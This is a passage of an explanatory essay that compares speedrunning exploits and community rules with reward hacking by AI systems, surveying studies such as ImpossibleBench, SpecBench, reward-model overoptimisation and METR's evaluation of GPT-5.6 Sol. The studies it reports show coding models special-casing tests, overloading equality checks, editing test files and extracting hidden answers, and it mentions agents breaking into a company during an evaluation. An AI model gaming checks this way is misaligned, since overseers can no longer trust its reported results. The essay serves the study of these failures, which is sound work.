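| *Ocarina of Time* | People | Beat Ganon without stale reference manipulation | 10:42 | Any% | 3:47.900 | 64% |
| *Super Mario World* | Tools | The game's own warps, no ending glitch | 9:54.35 | Ending glitch | 0:41.68 | 93% |

The saving in *Super Mario 64* is probably a little larger, because the 6:29 is Kanno's and Suigi now holds the 0-star record.

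Only the *Super Mario Bros.* rows use glitchless play as the baseline. The stricter rules in the other games still allow many glitches, so those percentages understate how much time all the glitches save together. For *Ocarina of Time*, the closest thing to a glitchless time is the 2003 record of 6 hours 45 minutes, set when the rules discouraged glitches. A modern runner would surely beat that time without using any.

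How much time exploits save depends on the shortcuts the designers built in, as well as on the exploits' depth. Exploits of movement and progress save more than half the time in *Super Mario 64* but only 3% in *Super Mario Bros.*, and much of the difference comes from those built-in shortcuts. The warpless category of *Super Mario Bros.* bans the built-in warp zones but allows glitches such as the wall jump, and its record is 18:49.972. The warp zones therefore save nearly 14 minutes, about a hundred times as much as all the glitches. Even so, playing without glitches slows the record more than playing with one hand. LeKukie has finished the game one-handed in 4:56.911, which is 2.6 seconds behind the any% record, while the glitchless record is 8.4 seconds behind it.

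How much an exploit is worth also depends on what runners could use instead. In *Super Mario World*, banning only code execution might add little time, because players can also reach the credits by changing the game mode directly. The 93% is the combined value of every known way to trigger the ending early.

### Unequal effort

If fewer people work on one category, its record will be further from the best possible time, and the exploit will look more or less valuable than it is. Tool-assisted speedruns (TASes) provide a check on this in *Super Mario Bros.* The glitchless record is 12 frames slower than the best glitchless TAS, and the any% record is two frames slower than the best TAS under its rules. That ten-frame difference can't explain the gap of about 500 frames between the two records, unless the makers of the glitchless TAS overlooked a great deal.

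The other games lack such a check, and runners can shift their effort quickly between categories. GamesRadar's *Super Mario Bros speedrun legend returns to the most competitive category* describes how Niftski took a break from any% after his January 2025 record to pursue other categories and games. That August, he took more than five seconds off the warpless record in one run, the category's largest single improvement in over ten years. Any% runners were competing over hundredths of a second at the time. On 30 September, the woodworking company Wyrmwood offered $5,000 and a Mario-themed table to whoever held the any% record on 1 January 2026. Niftski came back and set two records in October. averge11 beat him in December and won the prize.

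Runners in different categories also learn from each other. A glitchless runner can use everything that any% runners have discovered about frame rules and enemy behaviour, so the glitchless record doesn't show how fast players would be if nobody had ever looked for glitches.

### What counts as glitchless

The glitchless rules in *Super Mario Bros.* ban wall jumps, passing through walls, wrong warps, the flagpole glitch and the Bullet Bill glitch. These all plausibly exploit programming mistakes, but other communities have had to rule on techniques that involve no mistake.

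Players can manipulate luck by pressing a button at exactly the right moment to get a favourable random result. In one game's glitchless category, runners had begun to do this with a timer or metronome. The moderators banned it against the game's club leaders but still allowed it against ordinary club members. They also opened a new category that allows all such manipulation along with minor glitches, and asked runners to report older runs that needed to move there.

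No technical definition of a glitch would separate the leaders from the members. The moderators were deciding how much control over luck to allow in the kind of run they wanted. A glitchless record depends partly on such decisions, so a rule change can alter the measured value of a game's exploits even if nobody plays faster.

### Ban it, separate it or accept it

Players disagree about what cheating is. In a review of earlier research, Backus describes some who think that cheating must affect another player, so nobody can cheat in a single-player game. Others object even to written guides or a friend's help. Speedrunners mostly play single-player games, but a leaderboard ranks their runs against each other, so a community has to decide what counts as cheating.

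Twin Galaxies banned glitches and Speed Demos Archive accepted them, which makes *Super Mario Bros.* something like an experiment. In October 2006, shortly before andrewg's first run with glitches on Speed Demos Archive, the record was 5:05.397. Since then, runners have taken 2.7 seconds off that time without glitches and 11.1 seconds off it with them. By this comparison, about three quarters of the later progress in any% depended on allowing glitches.

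This comparison is imperfect, since today's glitchless rules may differ from those of Twin Galaxies. The two organisations also differed in openness, as well as in their attitude to glitches. Twin Galaxies often didn't release runners' videos, so other players couldn't tell how someone had set a record. Speed Demos Archive published its runs, which let players copy and improve each other's methods. Some of the progress after 2007 may have come from that openness.

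A community can also accept almost every glitch and still ban a particular input. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the ban on pressing left and right together matters mostly to keyboard players, who could easily do it. Runners may use nearly any device that prevents the combination and has no turbo function (automatic repeated presses of a button). In the forum thread *NES advantage*, one player explains that people on emulators disable the combination. The best TAS that uses it is 14 frames faster than the best one that doesn't. Time Extension's *We Are Now 0.3 Seconds Off Of Absolute Perfection* (2025) reported Niftski's announcement in January 2025 that he was 0.3 seconds from "absolute perfection", by which he meant perfection under the rules.

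The *Half-Life 2* community made a similar choice. Runners of this 2004 shooter gain speed by tapping the backward key just as they land from a jump. Holding the key longer slows them in the air, so the timing takes skill. A player explains in *I was reading the rules and came across something hilarious to me* how a controller removes that difficulty. If a runner tapes the stick slightly backwards, the game registers just enough backward movement to trigger the glitch, with little loss of speed in the air. The community banned the controller trick but kept the glitch, so its members accepted breaking the game's physics as long as it remained hard to do.

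The *Ocarina of Time* community accepted the deepest exploits in any%, but not the use of a second controller. It kept the older style of run, which includes the fight against Ganon, in a separate category. Both groups of runners can continue without having to agree on which version is the real game.

A separate category can also solve problems with hardware. In *Moving runs on Switch to separate category*, players of the NES version of *Donkey Kong* discuss a decision to separate runs on Nintendo's Switch because of how that console handles conflicting inputs. One runner whose world record had been moved agreed with the decision after reading the discussion. *Super Mario Bros.* players had the same concern, but one of them argued in *A SMB1 Thought After Excitebike Discussion (Switch Discussion)* that a ban would be "majorly unfair", since the Switch was the most accessible way to play the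 game on a modern Nintendo console. The best Switch run at the time was around 4:56, so the moderators had little reason to worry about the record.

### The vote on switching controllers

The hardest recent case in *Super Mario Bros.* concerned runners who switch between a keyboard and a controller during a run, because each makes different sections easier. *Question about changing controllers mid-run* quotes a strict *Super Mario 64* rule that lets a runner change controllers only if both assign buttons and stick movements in the same way. The player who asked the question wanted to use a keyboard for the backwards long jump because he found it very easy that way. Another player thought the rule probably forbade that.

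The *Super Mario Bros.* moderators instead voted eight to one in October 2025 to allow switching under certain conditions, according to Kotaku's *Super Mario Bros. Speedrunner Claims He's Being Sabotaged* (2026). Discord messages that Niftski later published indicate that averge11 supported switching at the time and planned to use it.

From January 2026, Niftski used switching to try to match the best TAS frame for frame, and shared his progress on individual levels. Members of the moderation team cited this progress as a reason to reconsider the rule. In February they voted 14 to 2 to ban switching. averge11, who held the record, and Niftski, who was second, had votes as informal consultants rather than moderators.

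On 30 March, Niftski released a video accusing averge11 of having "conspired with certain SMB1 leaderboard moderators and others" to rig the vote and sabotage his attempt. He alleged that averge11 was jealous and had turned people against him in private chats. He also alleged that LeKukie, who knew a lot about controllers and was also supposed to be a consultant, got access to the voting server only after the vote had closed. According to Kotaku, averge11 urged members to vote for the ban and successfully pushed to end the vote early, before several members had voted. Afterwards, people in a private server that averge11 used posted messages such as "no more Niftski".

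averge11 replied publicly that there was no excuse for some of the behaviour in Niftski's documents, but that this "was also never the point". The reply doesn't settle whether anyone rigged the vote. After more feedback from the community, the moderators reversed the ban in July.

At the time of the February vote, the record was only nine frames behind the best TAS, so at most nine frames were at stake, and perhaps none. LeKukie took the record in June, while the ban was in force. Digitec's *World record in 'Super Mario Bros.'* reports that he played the whole run on an original NES controller and changed his grip several times. It also says that Karl Jobst, a well-known speedrunning commentator, thinks controllers now have a slight advantage over keyboards, though many people used to think the opposite.

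There are reasonable arguments for and against the rule. It is hard to see why runners who may choose any approved device must choose only one, but using the best device for each section removes a trade-off that earlier record holders had to accept. The people best qualified to judge how much switching helps were also competing for the record, and two of them had votes.

### How the objective changes

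In most of these cases, players used an exploit first and the community wrote a rule about it afterwards. As long as every run had to beat Ganon to reach the credits, no category needed to require the fight. Once players found a way to reach the credits without fighting him, those who still wanted the fight had to write a rule requiring it. The 16-star category in *Super Mario 64* likewise preserves a requirement that players have since learned to avoid.

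These runners could see that a new run left out something they valued and change the objective for the next one, though the program stayed the same. Any% runners, playing the same program, could watch that run and decide that nothing was missing.

This way of correcting the objective depends on people noticing what happened. Video makes a skipped boss obvious, but it may not show which buttons a runner pressed. In the *Donkey Kong* discussion, one player suspected that a 14-year-old Wii run had benefited from the same input handling as the Switch runs, though he had not confirmed it. If he is right, the run was public all that time and the community did not recognise the advantage.

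People must also agree that an exploit misses the point, and agreement becomes harder once players have invested in it. During a *Super Mario 64* vote on assigning stick directions to buttons, one participant wanted a quick ban, before players found more uses for the technique and more leaderboard runs relied on it. The moderators of *Super Mario Bros.* withdrew their rule on switching after only four months, but Niftski had already built his attempt at a perfect run around it.

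## Do AI systems find deeper exploits when they search harder?

Researchers can vary the strength of a search more precisely than a speedrunning community can. They can train an AI system for longer, use a larger one or allow it more attempts, all while keeping the objective the same. Most of the experiments in this section use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually becomes more likely to take the actions that earn high rewards. An agent is reward hacking when it gets a high reward without doing what the designers wanted.

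A change of degree means that a system uses the same method more often or more efficiently, while a change of kind means that it starts using a different sort of method, such as editing a test instead of writing code that passes only that test. Telling them apart requires looking at what the system did as well as its score.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. The world contained walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes, and agents could grab objects and lock them in place. The hiders received a reward of 1 while they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

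| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers ride on top of boxes |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building a shelter |

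Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies after the locked ramps. The teams then played about 270 million more games, more than twice as many as they had played until then, before the seekers learned what the researchers called box surfing. The simulation lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, so a seeker can climb a locked ramp onto a box, grab the box, and ride it to the shelter by pushing.

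The earlier strategies in the table used boxes and ramps in ways the simulation's rules plainly allowed, but box surfing relied on a flaw in those rules. It ranks only as a movement exploit on the speedrunning scale. Baker and colleagues list other flaws that agents exploited, including inaccuracies in the simulated physics, and describe hiders who left the play area using boxes as a shield.

The comparison with speedrunning is also imperfect because each team searched against an opponent that kept changing. Seekers had little reason to ride boxes while they could still use the ramps, so losing the ramps may have contributed as much to the new strategy as the extra 270 million games did. More games were not always enough, since training never converged when the researchers made the agents learn from much smaller batches of experience.

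These discoveries would have been hard to detect from the rewards alone. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock all the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all.

### Bugs in two Atari games

A longer search also led to a bug in *Q\*bert*, a game in which the player hops between platforms. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on eight Atari games with an evolution strategy. Each round, this method makes 798 slightly altered copies of an agent, tests each one on the game, and combines the best 50 into the next round's agent.

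Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the training three times for each game. In *Q\*bert*, the best agent after the equivalent of one hour on 800 processors averaged 8,000 points. After five hours, the best agent averaged 263,242, while the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The best agent completed the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. The platforms began to blink, the game did not advance to the next level, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The researchers could not explain why. The agent could not do this reliably, and it scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games.

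Another *Q\*bert* agent lured an enemy into following it off the edge of the platforms. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, so the agent could do this over and over. It had found a loophole in the scoring rules, whereas the best agent had made the game malfunction.

The malfunction appeared only with longer training, and in just one run out of three. Luck may have mattered as much as the extra four hours, and the malfunction might also have appeared with several more one-hour runs.

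Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) report the second Atari bug in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents to play *Riverraid*, a game about flying a plane along a river, and rewarded them for surviving as long as possible with as little shooting as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued. Pan and colleagues call this a simulator bug, so it may lie in the software that runs the game on a modern computer rather than in the original game.

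In both cases, the agents were maximising a score, not hunting for glitches as speedrunners do. People recognised the bugs by watching the agents play. A glitch hunter would then find a bug's cause and look for other uses for it, which neither agent was built to do.

### When a larger model suddenly behaves differently

The *Riverraid* bug was a side finding in a broader experiment. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed objectives in four simulated settings and trained agents of different sizes on each. The largest agents had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) as the smallest. The researchers then measured how well each agent did on the true objective, which they had never used as its reward.

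| Setting | Flawed objectives | Larger agents did worse by the true objective | The change was sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Response to COVID | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| *Riverraid* | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars that had to join a motorway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller agents joined the motorway and slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road and never joined. This raised the average speed because most of the cars were already on the motorway and could keep moving, but the stopped cars never finished their journeys.

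This was a different kind of behaviour, but the agent did not use a glitch. It only braked, which the designers had allowed. They had assumed that an agent maximising average speed would join the traffic, much as the designers of *Ocarina of Time* assumed that players would need all the temples' equipment.

The COVID case is harder to classify. The larger agent imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, before many people were visibly ill, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because the true objective included the political damage from restrictions that seem unnecessary. Acting earlier could be a change of degree, and many people would call it the better policy. In the diabetes task, larger agents reduced the patient's risk but spent more on insulin than they saved in emergency care, without any sudden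 shift.

The changes may have been less sudden than they looked. Pan and colleagues labelled only 10 to 23 agents as acceptable or problematic for each of five traffic and COVID objectives, for use in a later test. With so few agents, a steep but continuous change between two neighbouring sizes could look like a jump. Such a change would still have been hard to anticipate, because in most cases the flawed and true objectives were strongly correlated, even for the agents that did badly. The researchers also tried to detect problematic agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller agent. Every detector did about as well as guessing, or worse, on at least one of the five objectives.

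### Smooth curves

Another experiment from the same year produced no jumps. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The prediction is a proxy for the person's preference. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of searching harder for answers that score well on this proxy.

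Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges, because asking people to judge enough answers would have been expensive. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold model's judgements. They then optimised a language model against the proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest. They checked the results with the gold model.

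They measured the strength of the search by how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original model's. This distance, *d*, is the square root of a standard quantity called the KL divergence. The gold score *R* followed these curves:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d* (*α* − *β d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d* (*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *α* sets how much the search helps at first and *β* sets how quickly that benefit declines, and both depend on the reward model and the method. The gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. In the formula for best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In the formula for reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

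Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. The prediction held, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. But the test covered a narrow range of search strength. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which rises only from 5.9 to 10.0 between 1,000 and 60,000 samples, so its square root, *d*, grows by 30%. By the same formulas, if the gold score peaked at 1,000 samples, bringing it back to its starting level would take about 50 billion.

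The experiment also recorded the language model's scores but not the methods it used to earn them. The model could have switched from one way of raising its proxy score to another, say from longer answers to more confident ones, without visibly changing the curve. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy actively, and that the curves might not hold for models that could. They suggested such manipulation might come with sudden changes. So their smooth curves are good evidence about weaker models but little evidence about whether a much stronger one would find a new kind of exploit.

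*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result by applying the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The curve fitted about twice as well as a simple quadratic when GPT-4 judged quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, however, that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the amount of preference data affects the curve.

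*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar gradual change. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, decided which criteria on a list each answer met, and a panel of three stronger models checked its decisions. Early in training, the panel rejected about 39% of the criteria the judge had newly credited. This share rose by about 25 percentage points during training, and the rise was similar for models of three sizes. Gao and colleagues had also found that a language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion.

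The extra exploitation did little harm in this case. If the researchers had picked the version of the model with the best score from the weak judge, its reward from the panel would have been between 0.45% and 1.81% lower than that of the best version available.

### Coding models and their tests

Developers often judge a coding model by whether its program passes automatic tests. This resembles a speedrun because the objective is exact and someone can examine how the model met it. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing coding problems to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions if the two disagreed. An honest solution would then fail, so every pass meant the model had cheated.

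Zhong and colleagues found four methods. The last column of the table applies the idea of ranking exploits by what they control, and is not from their paper.

| Method | How it works | What the model controls |
|---|---|---|
| Special-casing | The program recognises a test and returns the answer it expects | The answer to that test |
| Recording extra state | The program counts how often it has run and changes its answer accordingly | A series of answers |
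| Overloading a comparison | The program returns an object that counts as equal to anything | The result of the check |
| Modifying the tests | The model edits the test file | The test |

In speedrunning, deeper exploits usually require more knowledge. Here the models had permission to write to the test files, so the method that gave them the most control was also the easiest. Making those files read-only stopped that method but not the others. So the depth of an exploit depends on what the designers left possible as well as on how hard the model searches.

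On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their successful cheats. Anthropic's Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. More capable models generally cheated more often, and GPT-5, the best performer, cheated in 54% of these tasks. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models also differed in training, so greater capability may not explain why the OpenAI models used more varied methods.

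Instructions could matter more than the choice of model. On a simpler set of tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. The model was clearly able to cheat in both cases, so a low rate does not show that a model is unable to find an exploit.

A larger test appears to contradict the trend with capability. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large projects, from a file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set that combined those features. The paper measured reward hacking by the gap between the pass rates on the two sets. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models had smaller gaps.

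The gap also grew with the size of the project. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points for projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and none of the hidden ones.

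Some of these programs were plainly exploits. One agent, asked for a compiler, wrote 2,900 lines that mostly looked up the test inputs in a stored table. But a weak model that honestly tries to build a database and can't get the parts to work together will also pass the simple tests and fail the combined ones, so the gap includes honest failures as well as hacking. Stronger models could therefore have smaller gaps because they are better programmers, even if they are also better at cheating. *ImpossibleBench* avoids this problem because poor programming alone can't make a program pass an impossible test.

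### Larger models and more training

Other experiments from 2026 varied model size or training more directly, and size did not always have the same effect. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, among models trained to answer questions about images, larger ones hacked less. The lowest rate was still 11.9%, for a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward. Even a model of that size learned the wrong thing when the reward checked only the final outcome.

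*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) instead reports a threshold in one coding environment. Visible hacking appeared only in models large enough to work out, when asked directly, what the flawed evaluator would accept. If this holds elsewhere, researchers could get some warning before hacking starts by measuring that ability.

Training has a more consistent effect. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a closely related model that had additional reinforcement learning. R1-Zero hacked substantially more on the same tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had learned to hack in one environment then also cheated on ordinary programming problems. On a hard set of problems, 10% to 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. The rates were higher on an easier set, perhaps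 because hard problems also make it harder to cheat successfully.

### More attempts at the same task

Speedrunners mostly search by making more attempts. Zhong and colleagues compared models that could submit once with models that could submit up to ten times and learn which tests had failed. On average across the models, the extra attempts raised honest success on the original problems from 80% to 83% and cheating on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues did not report whether the later attempts used different methods.

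In *SpecBench*, an outer program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code. The typical gap between scores on the visible and hidden tests never reached zero, and the largest gaps often grew as the search went on. Some outer programs kept the version that did best on the visible tests, which can preserve an exploit as easily as a real improvement. This strategy led to the largest gap with OpenAI's Codex, but with another agent, OpenCode, it did better than a strategy that explored several versions in parallel. More search gave agents more chances to fit the visible tests but did not reliably improve their code.

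The number of attempts also matters during training. *SimHack* (2026) simulates reinforcement learning to predict when detectable reward hacking will begin. Changing the number of attempts per prompt, the size of the model or the speed of learning changed when hacking began, and the simulation predicted which set-ups would start sooner. This helps predict the timing of a known kind of hacking, but the paper does not test whether the simulation could predict a kind that was absent from the runs it was based on.

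*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) varied the difficulty of finding an exploit instead. Five models played the word-guessing game *Wordle* on a computer that also held a file containing the solution. The file was in plain view at the easiest of six levels, and was encrypted and hidden among many folders at the hardest. Each model played 30 games per level. Three models cheated less often as the file became harder to find. The other two cheated in every game at the easiest level and never at any other level, and the researchers left them out of their graph.

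The exploit was reading the file at every level, so the drop from 100% to zero was a change of degree, even though it looked abrupt. Whether a rate changes suddenly or smoothly does not prove whether a system has found a new kind of exploit.

### Eleven hours or more than 270

Cheating can also make it hard to measure what a model is able to do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the tasks in which the model cheated:

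| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The first rule resembles a glitchless leaderboard and the last resembles any%. But a speedrunner chooses a category before starting and can show their ability in each. A model that cheats on a task doesn't show whether it could have solved it honestly, so the first rule may underestimate the model. The model had cheated on several of the longest tasks, so leaving those attempts out removed the most informative data.

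The choice also affects how the model ranks against others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of its three estimates robust. It concluded from other test results and the longer trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR wrote that it had changed no conclusions as a result.

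In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Both exploits go further than special-casing a visible test, because the model obtained information the evaluators had tried to withhold. METR did not vary the model's size or number of attempts, so its results do not show whether harder search led to these methods. It also noted that the wording of the tasks and instructions can affect how much a model cheats.

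Exploits have also extended beyond the tests, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

### Changes of kind and changes of degree

The table sorts the results by what people observed the systems doing. A sudden change in score counts as a change of kind only if the method changed too.

| Result | What increased | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
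| Hide-and-seek | Training | Kind | Seekers began to use a flaw in the simulation |
| *Q\*bert* | Training | Kind | An agent made the game malfunction, though in only one run of three |
| Motorway traffic | Model size | Kind | Larger agents stopped joining the traffic |
| Insulin | Model size | Degree | Larger agents gave more insulin |
| Weak judge with a list of criteria | Training | Degree | The share of wrongly credited criteria rose gradually |
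| Solution file in *Wordle* | Ease of finding the file | Degree | Every cheat used the same exploit |
| COVID restrictions | Model size | Unclear | Acting earlier could be a new strategy or more of the old one |
| Reward models | Distance from the original model | Unclear | The researchers recorded scores, not methods |
| *ImpossibleBench* | Capability, across different models | Unclear | The models also differed in training |
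| *SpecBench* | Search steps | Unclear | The gap includes honest failures |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing in a controlled way | Unclear | METR had no weaker version for comparison |

The clearest shifts to new kinds of exploit come from simulated worlds and old games, where a person could watch an agent and see that it was doing something new. None of those agents gained the equivalent of control over a running program. Coding models have come closer, since some changed the check that was supposed to judge their work. But researchers have mostly compared finished models from different companies or counted how often a model cheats. *ImpossibleBench* shows that they can also record how it cheats. Nobody in these studies recorded this for one model at several stages of training, which would be the closest equivalent to the history of a speedrun.

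## Can the speedrunning record guide extrapolation from weak optimisers to strong ones?

Without a history of how one AI system's exploits changed during training, some people have used speedrunning as a substitute. Their argument runs as follows:

1. For decades, players searched a program that never changed for ways to finish it faster.
2. Their early finds were mostly better movement and shorter routes. Later they learned to change stored data and run their own code.
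3. The early record times gave no sign that the later kind of exploit existed.
4. An AI system in training also searches for whatever raises a fixed score, and the score is a proxy for what its designers want.
5. So if the gap between proxy and goal is small under weak optimisation, it may still be large under strong optimisation.

The history of *Ocarina of Time* supports extrapolating from weak optimisers to strong ones only with some qualifications. Players did not find exploits in strict order of depth, though they did gain control of the program last. They could not have foreseen the exploits from the record times, but they knew about a bottle glitch, and later about code execution, before either affected the record.

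The gap was also wide long before 2020. Skilled runners need about 3 hours 40 minutes to finish *Ocarina of Time* without glitches, according to Digital Trends' *How Zelda*. The any% record of July 2019 was 8% of that, so a fast time was no longer evidence that someone had played most of the game. The argument is strongest for an observer in about 2005, before runners began to skip large parts of the game.

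### Extremal Goodhart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can separate a measure from a goal. In its basic set-up, someone wants a high value of a goal *G* but can observe only a measure *M*, so they keep only the options where *M* is above some threshold. A higher threshold means stronger optimisation.

In the simplest case, called regressional Goodhart, *M* is *G* plus random noise. The options with the highest *M* tend to have a high *G*, but they also tend to have positive noise, so their *G* is predictably lower than their *M*. If *G* and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in *M* is a gain in *G*. That fraction stays the same however high *M* goes, so a researcher could measure it under weak optimisation and rely on it under strong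 optimisation.

This fails in extremal Goodhart, where selection leads to a region in which the old relationship no longer holds. Sometimes the researcher's formula was too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. In other cases the relationship itself changes at some boundary *a*:

*G* = *M* + *x* when *M* ≤ *a*

*G* = *M* + *y* when *M* > *a*

Measurements below a threshold can determine very precisely how a metric relates to a goal in that range, but they contain no information about the relationship above the threshold, or about where the threshold lies. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so the relationship between measured wind speed and damage changes at the instrument's limit.

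For a speedrun, *M* is speed and *G* might be how well someone plays the game the designers made. Nobody can play through the dungeons of *Ocarina of Time* in four minutes, so a run that fast must lie beyond the boundary. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system gets stronger.

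Speedruns also fit another of the four categories, causal Goodhart, which includes cases where someone changes the measure directly. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters grades, which doesn't improve learning. A credits warp is similar because it triggers the event that stops the clock without the play that normally leads to it.

Strong optimisation need not do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how the discrepancies between measure and goal are distributed. If the distribution has a long tail, meaning that very large discrepancies are rare but not negligible, optimising the measure can make things worse by the standard of the goal. Otherwise it may only stop helping. A glitch that skips most of a game is a very large discrepancy, and a short history of records may not contain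 one. The tail, which matters most, is therefore also the hardest part of the distribution to estimate from early data.

### Who has made the comparison?

In a short note on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, Jay Bailey suggested that the more convoluted glitches help people imagine what high optimisation pressure looks like, even at human or slightly superhuman levels. By slightly superhuman he meant a group of smart people achieving what no single person could. His note was aimed at people who accept that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) is possible, but who underestimate the difference between a bug-free program and a secure one. A bug-free program works in normal use, while a secure one also works when somebody deliberately pushes it towards the rare states where it might fail.

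Bailey offered this to build intuition, not as evidence of how often such failures happen. Sevilla wanted to use the records as evidence, and argued in *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning* that they could help researchers understand AI alignment, scientific discovery and the statistics of extreme values. One reader agreed that speedrunning was connected to misaligned AI but doubted that it could predict technological progress. The reader's reason was that speedruns cannot take less than zero seconds, whereas technologies have improved by several orders of magnitude.

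The reader suggested dividing the first record time by the current one. If a record falls from 60 seconds to 15 and then to 1, the second cut saves less time than the first, but the ratio rises from 4 to 60. This score has no upper limit, though using it doesn't make a game easier to break.

### Two forecasts from late 2019

The any% record for *Ocarina of Time* fell from 18:10 in August 2014 to 16:58 in July 2019, or about 15 seconds a year. A forecaster extrapolating from those times alone in autumn 2019 would have expected the record to reach 3:47, where it stands today, in the 2070s.

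A forecaster using the power law would have expected even less. If the 16:58 was the fiftieth record, Erdil and Sevilla's averages imply that the next one would typically save about 2 seconds, with a 95% range from 0.2 to 24 seconds. The first record that Kotaku reported with the new technique, 13:48, saved 190 seconds. Under the model, the chance of a gain at least that large was about 1 in 9,000, or about 1 in 900 if the 16:58 was only the twentieth record. The test favours the model, because the averages use data up to 2022, which nobody had in 2019. The model's failure is not surprising, because it leaves out trend breaks.

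People who knew the game made similar mistakes. Zelda Universe's *Ocarina of Time's new any% speedrun record is now under 17 minutes* (2019) suggested that the next record might take another four years, "unless something new is discovered". That condition kept the forecast from being wrong, but didn't indicate how likely a discovery was. On 3 December, Crombie (2019) reported in *Zelda Runners* that players had achieved code execution. He thought it "unlikely to show up in any% any time soon", because changing exact pieces of memory was so difficult in a real run, but runners set records with it the next month.

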